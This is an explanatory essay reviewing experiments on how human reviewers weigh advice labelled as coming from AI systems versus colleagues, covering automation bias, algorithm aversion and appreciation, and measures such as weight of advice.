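# How human reviewers should scrutinise AI-generated advice compared with human-generated advice

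## What would it mean to check AI advice and human advice in the same way?

People who approve or act on advice now get much of it from AI systems as well as from colleagues. A radiologist may see an AI's suggested diagnosis beside the X-ray, and a programmer may open a fault report that an AI wrote. Such advice can be a recommendation, a finding, a score or a draft. It counts as advice if a person, the reviewer, can still accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. Psychologists, medical researchers and computer scientists have studied how reviewers treat advice from machines, and many ask whether reviewers trust it too much or too little. Employers and regulators face the more practical question of whether a reviewer should check a machine's advice in the same way as a colleague's.

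A recruiter is filling the post of head of quality management at a car company. She has a two-page résumé, a list of selection criteria and a prescreening result that marks the applicant as suitable. The result could come from Julia Schmid, a colleague who joined the company recently, or from AI-Hire, a screening program that the company installed recently. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) put students, and later human-resources staff, in roughly this position. Each participant judged 16 résumés, half of which met the criteria. A control group worked without advice, and everyone else saw prescreening results that were right three times in four. Some read that Ms Schmid had done the prescreening and others that AI-Hire had.

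### Standard, procedure and effort

The recruiter can hold both verdicts to the same standard of correctness. "Suitable" is right only if the résumé meets the criteria, whether the verdict came from Ms Schmid or AI-Hire. Suppose the criteria require five years in quality management and the résumé shows four and a half. The recruiter applies two standards if she accepts Ms Schmid's verdict of "suitable", assuming Ms Schmid had her reasons, but turns the applicant down when AI-Hire gives the same verdict.

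Using the same procedure is a different matter, because it means taking the same steps. The obvious way for her to check Ms Schmid's verdict is to ask what Ms Schmid made of the missing half-year. With AI-Hire, it may make more sense to check whether the program read the dates correctly off the page. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Do as AI say*, a study of physicians reading chest X-rays, that automated recommendations usually don't allow the back-and-forth that physicians have with one another. Conversational systems have since narrowed that gap, but questioning a colleague is still different from inspecting a program's input. Requiring identical steps for both verdicts would either drop a useful check or add a pointless one.

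Checks can also differ in effort, meaning the time and attention the reviewer spends. Recruiters don't have time to check everything. Cecil and colleagues gave participants in their first experiment 45 seconds per résumé, on the ground that real recruiters take less than a minute on average.

The recruiter can keep one standard while varying the procedure and the effort. She might ask Ms Schmid a single question about the one odd entry, then spend four minutes comparing AI-Hire's reading of the dates with the document, and in both cases approve only an applicant who meets the list. She could also spend two minutes on the same checklist for each verdict, but forgive the missing half-year only when a colleague had overlooked it. The procedure and effort would then be equal but the standard would not, which is probably the worst arrangement because it looks fair from outside.

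Differential scrutiny is checking advice by a different procedure, or with different effort, because of its source. It does not require a double standard. Whether it is sensible depends largely on how often each source errs and how much harm a missed error does. But people can misunderstand each other before they discuss whether it is sensible, because someone who complains that AI advice "is held to a higher standard" may mean only that reviewers spend longer on it.

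### How experimenters measure the pull of advice

Psychologists study advice using a setup called a judge–adviser system. One person, the judge, answers a question, receives advice from an adviser, and then alone decides the final answer.

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, showed more than 1,100 crowdworkers advice that was the same whether it appeared beside a small icon of a person or a computer. The tasks included naming the city in a photograph and deciding whether an online comment was sarcastic. Participants answered on a sliding scale from "definitely" one option to "definitely" the other, saw the advice, and answered again. The experimenters built the advice from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants and told everyone that the source was 80% accurate.

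The usual measure of what happens between the two answers is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a homeowner guesses that a roof repair will cost €4,000, an adviser estimates €6,000, and the homeowner then settles on €4,500. The weight of advice is (4,500 − 4,000) / (6,000 − 4,000), or 0.25, because the homeowner moved a quarter of the way towards the adviser's figure. Staying at €4,000 would give 0, and moving to €6,000 would give 1.

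The ratio is undefined if the first guess equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. If the first guess is close to the advice, small movements produce large numbers. A homeowner who starts at €5,900, is advised €6,000 and ends at €6,300 scores 4. Researchers therefore cap the value, usually at 1. Vodrahalli and colleagues capped it at 5 because they wanted to see the people who came out more confident than their adviser. They also measured whether people moved separately from how far they moved, and found that the label affected how often people moved but had little effect on how far.

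A bigger limitation is that the formula leaves out the true cost of the repair, so the weight of advice measures only influence. If the roof costs €4,000, moving to €4,500 made the homeowner's estimate worse, and if it costs €6,000, the homeowner should have moved further.

For a yes-or-no verdict such as "suitable", researchers generally count how often people change their answers instead. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public, measures the share of answers that people changed after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Effort needs a separate measure, usually response time, because it can change when acceptance does not. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked people to agree or disagree with advice about bone fractures.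 In their first experiment, people took about 90 milliseconds longer over advice labelled as AI, yet agreed with it about as often.

In the standard experiment, the judge commits to an answer before seeing any advice, but many reviewers do not. The recruiter sees the verdict already attached to the résumé, and the physicians in the study by Gaube and colleagues saw the advice together with the X-ray. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI advice and found that 20 of them asked for a first answer before showing the advice. Researchers need that first answer to measure how much the advice changes people's judgments. But *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a set of experiments on matching faces, cites preliminary evidence that people who decide for themselves first are less likely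 to follow a wrong prediction. If that holds, experiments that ask for a first answer make reviewers look somewhat more independent than they are at work.

### The vocabulary of misplaced reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking other available evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring advice, quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a writer who runs a spell-checker instead of rereading a letter shows automation bias even if the letter contains no mistakes.

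A writer who uses a spellchecker can make two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, such as letting the program change a client's surname into a common noun. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not report it, such as sending "form" instead of "from" because no red line appeared.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that produced both omission and commission errors. The experimenters gave 120 medical students lists of drugs to prescribe for imaginary patients, with one dangerous prescription in each list. Students could check a standard drug reference on screen, and were told beforehand that the prescribing software's alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. In some scenarios the software gave no alerts. In others, the experimenters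 set it to give no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios and withheld the safe drug in 7.4%. With the incorrect alerts, they missed the dangerous drug in 77.8% (omission errors) and withheld the safe one in 64.3% (commission errors).

Algorithm aversion is giving less weight to advice because it comes from a machine. For example, a driver might ignore a navigation app's route through the back streets, then take the same route a week later because a neighbour recommends it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* likewise defines aversion as discounting guidance for its origin rather than its content or usefulness. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that earlier researchers used the term more narrowly, for people who drop an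 algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still outperforms the human alternative.

Algorithm appreciation is the opposite of algorithm aversion. A person gives advice more weight because a machine produced it. For example, a shopper might doubt a sales assistant's advice to buy a size 42, then order a 42 because the shop's online fitting tool recommends it.

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, a driver might follow a navigation app across town but stop following it at a sign that reads "bridge closed". Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance.

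Aversion and appreciation are defined by comparing a machine with a person, but automation bias, as Mosier and colleagues defined it, requires no such comparison. Someone shows automation bias by following the machine and leaving other evidence unread.

### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

We can't tell from a high acceptance rate alone whether a recruiter is rubber-stamping AI-Hire's verdicts. Suppose 90 out of 100 verdicts are right. A recruiter who accepts those 90 and rejects the ten wrong ones has reviewed them perfectly. Another who accepts 90 at random has the same acceptance rate, but on average she lets through nine of the ten wrong ones.

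Acceptance rates can mislead when someone compares sources. If a recruiter accepts 95% of Ms Schmid's verdicts and 80% of AI-Hire's, the recruiter may be averse to software, or may have noticed that Ms Schmid is right 95% of the time and AI-Hire 80%. An acceptance rate is hard to interpret without the source's base rate, which is the share of its advice that turns out to be right.

Even a score that takes correctness into account can rise without people getting better at telling good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not measurably help people distinguish right advice from wrong, since their effect on acceptance was statistically no different for the two. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without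 explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. When most advice is right, accepting more of all of it raises the score. If 75 of 100 pieces of advice are right and people become four percentage points more likely to accept any piece, they make three more correct acceptances and one fewer correct rejection, so the score rises by two points.

Researchers have tried to fix this by recording the first answer, the advice and the final answer together. Raees and Papangelis set out the eight possible combinations and how two measurement approaches classify them. The traditional approach uses only the advice and the final answer. The stricter approach, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, also uses the person's first answer.

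| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional reading | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
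| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

The traditional reading counts a recruiter as over-reliant if she wrongly judges an applicant suitable and keeps that view after AI-Hire gives the same verdict, even though the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases and count only those in which exactly one of the two, person or adviser, was right at the start. They report two shares. The first is how often the person switched to the right answer when the person was wrong and the advice was right. The second is how often the person kept the right answer when the person was right and the advice was wrong. A reviewer who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first share and zero on the second.

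### What a human label adds

All of these measures can show that people accept wrong AI advice, but not that they accept it because it came from an AI system. To test that, an experiment has to present the same wrong advice labelled as coming from a person as well.

Suppose reviewers accept 40% of the wrong verdicts given by a program, AI-Hire. If they also accept 40% of the same verdicts when these are attributed to their colleague Ms Schmid, they are too ready to accept advice from either source, and a warning label on the software will not fix that. If they accept only 20% from Ms Schmid, labelling the verdicts as the program's makes reviewers more likely to accept errors. If they accept 55% from her, they are already stricter with the program than with their colleague, and it is her verdicts that need closer checking.

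The prescribing experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because Lyell and colleagues compared wrong alerts with no alerts. Their students plainly over-relied on the software, but perhaps they would have relied just as heavily on a pharmacist's note that overlooked the same dangerous drug. The face-matching experiments found a steep fall in performance whenever the AI prediction was wrong, but that result alone leaves the same question open. Gaube and colleagues also object to using "no advice" as the baseline. Checking an answer is a different task from producing one, so comparing advice with no advice changes the task as well as the adviser.

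The study kept the task fixed. Human experts wrote all the advice, right and wrong, and the experimenters presented it to 265 physicians as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy under both labels, much as it did in the résumé experiments.

The human and machine labels need to match in other respects, though. If the human adviser is called an "experienced radiologist", a reviewer might reasonably defer to the expertise rather than to the fact that the adviser is human. Van Maanen and colleagues attributed the human advice to other lay participants in one experiment and to expert radiologists in the next, which at least shows whether a result holds when the adviser's status changes. Cecil and colleagues presented both advisers as new to the company. Correct advice also has to appear under both labels, because otherwise a group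 that rejects everything from the machine would appear to be good at spotting its errors.

Holding the advice constant also removes real differences, since AI systems and people write differently and make different mistakes. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) addresses the difference in writing by having participants rate both the same advice under different labels and different advice under the same label. Both changes affected the ratings. AI-written advice was rated higher when it was labelled as an expert's, and when both texts were labelled as AI, participants found the expert's more readable. Comparing a real chatbot's advice with a real adviser's would mix the two effects. A relabelling experiment cannot show whether AI advice is wrong more often, or wrong in ways that are harder to catch, because the experimenter deliberately keeps the errors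 the same under each label.

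## Do reviewers treat the same advice differently when told a machine produced it?

Reviewers sometimes treat identical advice differently when told a machine produced it. In some experiments people follow a machine more readily than a person, and in others less readily. An experiment with Greek schoolteachers is the most relevant to reviewing, because the teachers were professionals correcting someone else's judgment and the experimenters knew the right answer.

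### A wrong mark from a colleague or a program

For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) recruited 1,339 working teachers through school email lists, regional school boards and professional forums. Each teacher read one student's answers to an exercise in the teacher's subject, next to a list showing which of the five answers were right. The work already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A computer randomly assigned each teacher to read that either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system had given the mark.

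The mark of 5 was always wrong by three points. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. Teachers could work this out by counting the right answers, so the task tested their willingness to overrule a mark more than their ability to find a hidden mistake.

Teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. The main measure, the grading fairness gap, is the distance between that mark and the fair one:

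grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who leaves the harsh score of 5 unchanged has a gap of 3. Raising it to 7 leaves a gap of 1, and so does overshooting to 9.

When the harsh mark came from a colleague, the average gap was 1.39 points, which means teachers gave the student back about 1.6 of the three missing points. When the same mark came from the grading system, the average gap was 1.59 points, and teachers gave back about 1.4.

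After Goulas and colleagues adjusted for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and several other characteristics, the difference between the labels grew from 0.20 to 0.30 points, which is 22% of the gap under the human label. News coverage repeats the 22%, but the unadjusted averages give about 14%. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference, or the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, is 0.10 to 0.50 points. So the label probably did matter for harsh marks, but it is hard to say how much.

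For lenient marks, the average gap was 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the interval around the adjusted difference, from −0.63 to 0.41, is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues do report that the harsh and lenient effects differ significantly when they analyse all the teachers together. The lenient result alone, however, can't rule out that teachers also defer more to lenient marks when they are labelled as AI.

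Teachers also left larger errors in the lenient version, whichever label they saw, presumably because many don't like giving a student 2 out of 10. The paper's introduction says they fully closed the gap when the AI was too generous, but its averages show that about 1.8 of the three surplus points remained. For marks labelled as a colleague's, the remaining gap was more than half a point larger in the lenient version than in the harsh one, a bigger difference than the AI label made in either version.

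### What the teachers thought of the grader

After marking, the teachers rated the grader's ability, intent, fairness and responsibility, and whether its reasons were understandable, on a scale from −5 to +5. They rated the AI system well below a colleague, by around two points on several of these measures in the lenient version. Asked about AI in general, they were neutral on whether it could grade fairly (0.03 on average). They were slightly unwilling to let it grade (−1.03) and had ethical doubts about it (−1.33). One asked whether an AI could allow for a student's absence through illness. Almost half of the teachers (48%) already used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons.

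The teachers as a group thought less of the AI grader but still left more of its harsh error in place. Megalokonomou described this to the psychology news site PsyPost as a mismatch between what teachers said and what they did. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way," she says in Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026). The first half of her statement is fair, but the second goes further than the data. Teachers who rated the grader's ability higher tended to leave larger gaps, so within the sample distrust went with more correction. The headline of Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, also contradicts the teachers' own ratings.

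Megalokonomou explains the effect in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." She adds that a lenient AI doesn't get the same benefit of the doubt. To test this, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step, in this case what teachers thought of the grader. Perceived ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300-point effect, or 73%, and perceived responsibility for 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the analysis took each rating separately, and teachers who rated the grader highly on one tended to rate it highly on the others.

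There are two reasons to be careful with this. Teachers rated the grader after they had entered their marks, so someone who had just let a 5 stand may have justified that decision by rating the grader as able. The paper's statements about perceived ability are also hard to reconcile, because it describes the AI label as raising perceived ability in the harsh version but elsewhere reports that teachers saw more ability in the human grader in both versions. Goulas and colleagues call the mediation results suggestive.

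The extra deference to harsh AI marks was largest among humanities teachers (0.53 points), teachers who described themselves as good with technology (0.49), those under 51 (0.46) and those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44). It was close to zero among older teachers, science and mathematics teachers, those with only a first degree and those less comfortable with technology. These estimates don't prove that the groups differ. The intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age, and Goulas and colleagues ask readers to treat them cautiously. If the pattern is real, schools that ask their most technically confident staff to check AI marks may be choosing the wrong people.

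### How far the teachers' results reach

Each teacher marked a single exercise in a survey that took about seven minutes, and no real student's grade depended on the answer. The teachers all worked in Greece, but they were older than Greek teachers in general (49 on average, against 40) and more of them had doctorates. A working teacher who checks 30 machine-marked essays in one evening has no list of right answers to compare them with. Goulas and colleagues think ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure could make teachers rely more on either the machine or their own judgment.

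The experiment also used only one wrong mark, a 5, and one size of error. The researchers made the 5 harsh or lenient by changing the student's answers, so teachers judged good work in the harsh version and poor work in the lenient one. Teachers who seemed to be responding to a strict machine may therefore have been responding partly to a strong student. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the student's work the same and changing the mark, for example by giving a script worth 5 either an 8 or a 2.

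The paper's claim to be the first experimental evidence on whether experts can correct algorithmic input overlooks Gaube and colleagues' experiment with physicians, published five years earlier. However, the human adviser in that experiment was an experienced radiologist and not just a colleague.

### Aversion after an error, appreciation before one

Psychologists already disagreed about machine advice a decade before the Greek experiment. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to tie their pay to the forecasts of either a human or a statistical algorithm. Some participants first watched the algorithm make forecasts. The paper reports that they were less confident in the algorithm than those who had not, and less likely to choose it over a human who forecast worse, even when they had seen it beat the human.

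Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. For example, a wine merchant whose buyer and software both overestimate Christmas sales by 200 bottles might excuse the buyer because December is always difficult, but cancel the software.

Many later writers cited the paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) complained in a footnote to *Algorithm appreciation* that the earlier paper is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, not about how often people use algorithms. Across their six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included numerical estimates about a picture and forecasts of how popular songs would be. People even preferred the algorithm for forecasts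 of romantic attraction.

Logg and colleagues found that the preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professionals who regularly made forecasts, who relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Reviewers usually have both a view of their own and some expertise, so these results suggest that teachers would be sceptical. The Greek teachers behaved differently, at least with harsh marks. Perhaps expertise in marking doesn't work like expertise in forecasting. But the gap between professionals and lay people may also reflect some other difference between them, because researchers can't assign expertise at random.

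Researchers linked to the University of Georgia used the Remote Associates Test, in which people look for one word that connects three others (Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter, 2022, *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*). For "base", "room" and "bowling", the answer is "ball". The 154 online participants gave an answer, saw a hint that supposedly came from an algorithm or from a person, and could then change their answer, according to the university's account, *Did my computer say it best?* (Terry College of Business).

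Participants were 92.3% more likely to use a hint when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. That is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 77%. They preferred the algorithm's hints whether the hints were good or bad. People who took the algorithm's advice were also twice as confident in their answers as people who took a person's, although they were 13% less likely to be right. Schecter was rightly reluctant to conclude that the label made anyone do worse, because the comparison covers only people who chose to take a hint, and those who took the algorithm's may have differed from those who took a person's.

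### Which human the machine is compared with

The Greek teachers compared an AI system with a colleague. An experiment at the University of Osaka suggests that a different human might have changed the result. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to read 30 short Japanese news articles. People had written some of them, GPT-2, an early language model, had written others, and the rest began with human text and ended with GPT-2's. The students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or another student, and then answered again. Their pay depended partly on accuracy, but they learned how they had done only at the end.

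In the 2023 and 2024 sessions, with 87 students, the average weight of advice (how far students moved from their own estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance) was 0.59 for ChatGPT and 0.33 for fellow students. ChatGPT's advice was barely better, averaging 0.721 against 0.719 for the students' advice on a scale where 1 is a perfect estimate.

Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students in 2025 and added professional linguists as advisers. The weight of advice was 0.55 for the linguists, 0.51 for ChatGPT and 0.32 for students from earlier sessions. On these numbers, whether people prefer AI advice to human advice depends on which humans give it. The linguists' estimates were, on average, a little less accurate than ChatGPT's, but the researchers warn against comparing the two because they had not paid the linguists for accuracy.

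The weight given to ChatGPT fell from 0.59 in the earlier sessions to 0.51 in 2025, while the weight given to other students hardly changed. Fu and Hanaki suspect that people's beliefs about AI detection had shifted over time. That is plausible, but participants in the later sessions also answered a questionnaire about those beliefs at the beginning of the experiment instead of the end.

Each adviser in this experiment supplied its own estimates, whereas the teachers' experiment relabelled identical advice, so students here could respond to the numbers as well as to the source. Another student's guess is also easy to ignore. To a recruiter, Ms Schmid is a colleague with a job title, so her verdict probably carries more weight than a fellow student's but less than a linguistics professor's.

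### Whether people react to the label or to the writing

Outside experiments, advice usually carries signs of its origin besides a label, such as its writing style. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, varied writing style and label separately in an experiment with 285 US adults. They had a version of ChatGPT answer eight personal finance questions, on topics such as credit card debt and travel insurance. They then rewrote each answer by hand, once in the style of a certified financial planner and once in that of an online community, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Participants saw these texts with a correct source label, an incorrect one or none.

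Style had a broader effect than the label. The planner-style text scored about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread) higher than the AI-style text on a combined rating of readability, reasoning and fit to the person's situation. Participants' worry that it would mislead or cause harm was also about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. Compared with no label, an AI label made no significant difference to these ratings, but a planner's label did, mainly by making the source seem more knowledgeable.

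In a separate task, participants ranked all three versions of an answer, shown side by side. Of those who saw no labels, 47.8% put the planner-style text first and 20.7% the AI-style text. Across all groups, only 7% said the stated source had influenced their ranking. People don't always know what influenced them, but in this case the ratings are consistent with what they said.

*Trustworthy FinAInce* found no sign that the effect of style depended on the label. But *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, a second analysis of the same participants, reports that wrong labels reduced the planner style's lead in one respect, how well the advice fitted the person's situation. It also suggests that an AI label may make people read more critically, because differences in style were clearest under that label. This suggestion rests on descriptive comparisons, which the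 paper says are not causal evidence, so it needs to be tested in another experiment.

Participants rated how comfortable they would feel following the advice, but they didn't invest any money. The advice was sound in every version, so the experiment didn't test whether a planner's style would make reviewers more likely to accept a bad recommendation. That would be worth knowing now that any chatbot can write like a planner.

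### Explanations for the conflicting results

One proposed explanation is that people judge advice differently when they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) that separated bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must accept or reject it. Bystanders rated AI and human advice about equally, while decision-makers generally preferred human advice. For example, someone might rate an AI's health plan as highly as a doctor's but follow only the doctor's.

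Reviewers make decisions, so this explanation predicts that they will favour a colleague's advice. Yet the students in Osaka and the people solving word puzzles had to commit to an answer, and both groups leaned towards the machine. The Greek teachers had to commit too, by entering a mark. Sorting past studies into two groups also can't show that having to act caused the difference, because studies of health plans and studies of written texts, for example, differ in many other ways.

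Another finding from the meta-analysis may still support the idea. The preference for humans weakened when the decision felt psychologically distant, for example because it had little personal relevance. Word puzzles and news articles are distant in this sense. A teacher's mark affects somebody else's child, and most professional reviewers also decide about other people's money, health or jobs. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, a summary of Logg and colleagues' paper, suggests that earlier experiments may have disagreed because some asked people to decide for themselves and others asked them to decide for someone else, and calls this a question for future research. It is still a conjecture about how reviewers behave. A simple test would give people the same pension advice and ask half of them to decide for themselves and half for a client.

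Dietvorst and colleagues tested another explanation, that the response depends on whether people have watched the algorithm at work. Showing people its forecasts made them less willing to use it. This fits the Osaka results, since those students got no feedback and had little reason to lose confidence. It fits the Greek results less well, because the teachers were shown a visible mistake and still deferred to the machine more than to a colleague who made the same one. But they saw only one mistake, and they may not have recognised it, because a 5 can also look like a strict marker's honest opinion. They also had no earlier marks to judge the grader by, as a teacher who uses the same program all year would.

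People could also prefer machines because they assume that machines are more accurate. *Putting a human in the loop* addresses this with an experiment in which participants chose between advisers they knew to be equally accurate on average. They still chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust the recommendation afterwards. Reviewers can nearly always adjust what they receive, so this control may make them more willing to start from a machine's draft. The experiment doesn't show whether they then check the draft properly.

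Whether people say they prefer advice from a human or an AI depends on the topic. In *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 people rated their preference on ten topics, from 0 for AI to 100 for a human. The average answer was 63, and only technology and software fell on the AI side, at 46. The preference for a human was strongest for dating and relationships.

People's use of advice follows this pattern much less closely. The Georgia researchers switched from counting objects to word association, expecting that a more creative task might change the result, but participants still preferred the algorithm. Among the Greek teachers, humanities specialists deferred most, although one would expect people to want human judgment in those subjects. Such a teacher could easily say in a survey that a machine should never mark essays, yet leave a machine's mark of 5 unchanged.

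People may rely more on algorithms when a task is harder, but this is not a general rule. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, an earlier study by the Georgia researchers, reports the effect in its title. Fu and Hanaki expected students in Osaka to lean more on advice when articles mixed human and machine text, because they thought such articles would be harder to judge. The students gave advice about the same weight whatever the mix.

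There is direct evidence that the direction of the error matters, because Goulas and colleagues assigned harsh and lenient marks at random. Direction could explain some of the older disagreement, since an experiment that mixes advice that is too high and too low may average out two different reactions. But the evidence comes from a single experiment in which direction and the quality of the student's work changed together. It is a guess that a strict machine would also look competent when it rejects a loan or flags a harmless mole.

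Kapadia and colleagues tested the effect of writing style directly, but style can't explain the whole conflict. The Greek teachers saw only a number and the Osaka students saw only a position on a slider, so neither group had any prose to judge. Style is more likely to matter when reviewers assess written advice, such as reports and summaries, where it may matter more than the label.

Some of the conflict may arise because studies measure different acts, such as choosing an adviser, moving towards an estimate, rating a text or correcting a mark. A person could favour the machine in one and the human in another. Acceptance rates can also miss differences in effort. In a study by Van Maanen and colleagues, participants took longer over AI advice about bone fractures than over human advice but accepted it about as often. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until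 there is enough to agree or disagree. The model fitted the data best when people gathered evidence equally fast for both sources but wanted more of it before deciding on AI advice, and in that sense were more careful with it.

Goulas and colleagues measured the marks teachers gave, not how closely they looked at the student's answers, so the experiment can't show how careful the teachers were. Those who let the machine's 5 stand may not have checked the list of right answers. They may equally have counted four right answers out of five, seen that the work deserved an 8, and decided there must be a reason for the machine's lower mark.

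## Why do reviewers let wrong machine advice through?

In 1992, Mosier and colleagues put pilots in a simulated cockpit with an engine on fire. An automated checklist told them to shut down the other engine. Cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, but 75% of the pilots followed it. Of the pilots who used a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites the experiment as early evidence that automation can override trained habits.

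The study did not compare the machine with a human adviser. Pilots with a paper checklist presumably had to work out for themselves which engine was burning, so the gap of 50 percentage points, like the one in the prescribing experiment, mostly reflects the difference between getting wrong advice and getting none.

### Not looking, and looking but deferring

The 75% could include both pilots who never looked at the instruments and pilots who saw that the instruments contradicted the checklist but followed the checklist anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first behaviour weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. The Greek teachers' marks don't distinguish between the two either.

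Weak automation bias may occur because searching for evidence is tiring, so people use the machine's output as a shortcut. In strong automation bias, people look at the evidence but may trust the machine more.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the weak form can amount to negligence. A reviewer who doesn't look at the instruments means no harm, but has the evidence within reach, has a duty to use it, and ought to know better. They count evidence as within reach only if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise the contradiction without unreasonable burden. If a reviewer fails to check alerts because they have to clear 300 in an hour, the blame seems to belong to whoever set the workload.

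The charge of negligence doesn't fit the strong form, because the reviewer did look. Jovchevski and colleagues object instead that the reviewer gives up a judgment the job required. They accept that deferring can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on something people can't verify.

Jovchevski and colleagues take some of their evidence for the strong form from a study by Rosbach and colleagues, who asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI. The change improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues report the 38 cases as a rate of 7%, but that is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right. As a share of the cases where the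 expert was right and the AI wrong, the figure must be higher. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Deferring to a good system can be sensible when an expert feels unsure, and the pathology experiment did not control for confidence. But being unsure doesn't excuse an expert who has a specific reason to distrust the system in the case at hand. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who judges an applicant creditworthy but isn't confident about it. The AI rates the applicant as high-risk, and the officer defers to it despite knowing that the AI's training data contained too few people with irregular incomes like this applicant's.

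The example is persuasive, but it doesn't settle the pathologists' case, because they may have had no such reason. Switching left them slightly worse off on average, though they could not have known that at the time.

A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues gives better support, because it includes a human adviser. Participants studied another player's past choices, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated when they had no advice, and 44% did when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from an expert made no significant difference.

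### The cost of disagreeing

Rejecting advice often takes more work than accepting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of that extra work on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly read from it, and the worker marked the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually prepared the values by hand, so they controlled where the errors were.

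The researchers varied three things at random. Some workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect, while others only had to tick a box. The first three values were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the workers could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 fee, by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then scored everyone on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

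Workers who had to type in a correction flagged fewer values and let more errors through. Beck and colleagues describe this in their abstract as reduced engagement. But these workers were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% against 66%, because they rejected fewer correct values. Perhaps having to write down the right number made people drop objections they couldn't support. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics, so the extra step seems to have made people more willing to accept values without making them worse at the task.

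The early errors made no measurable difference, which is surprising given Dietvorst and colleagues' results. Some workers probably didn't notice those errors, so they had no reason to lose confidence.

The bonus didn't help either. Beck and colleagues suggest that it was too small, that it looked out of reach, or that people were already doing their best.

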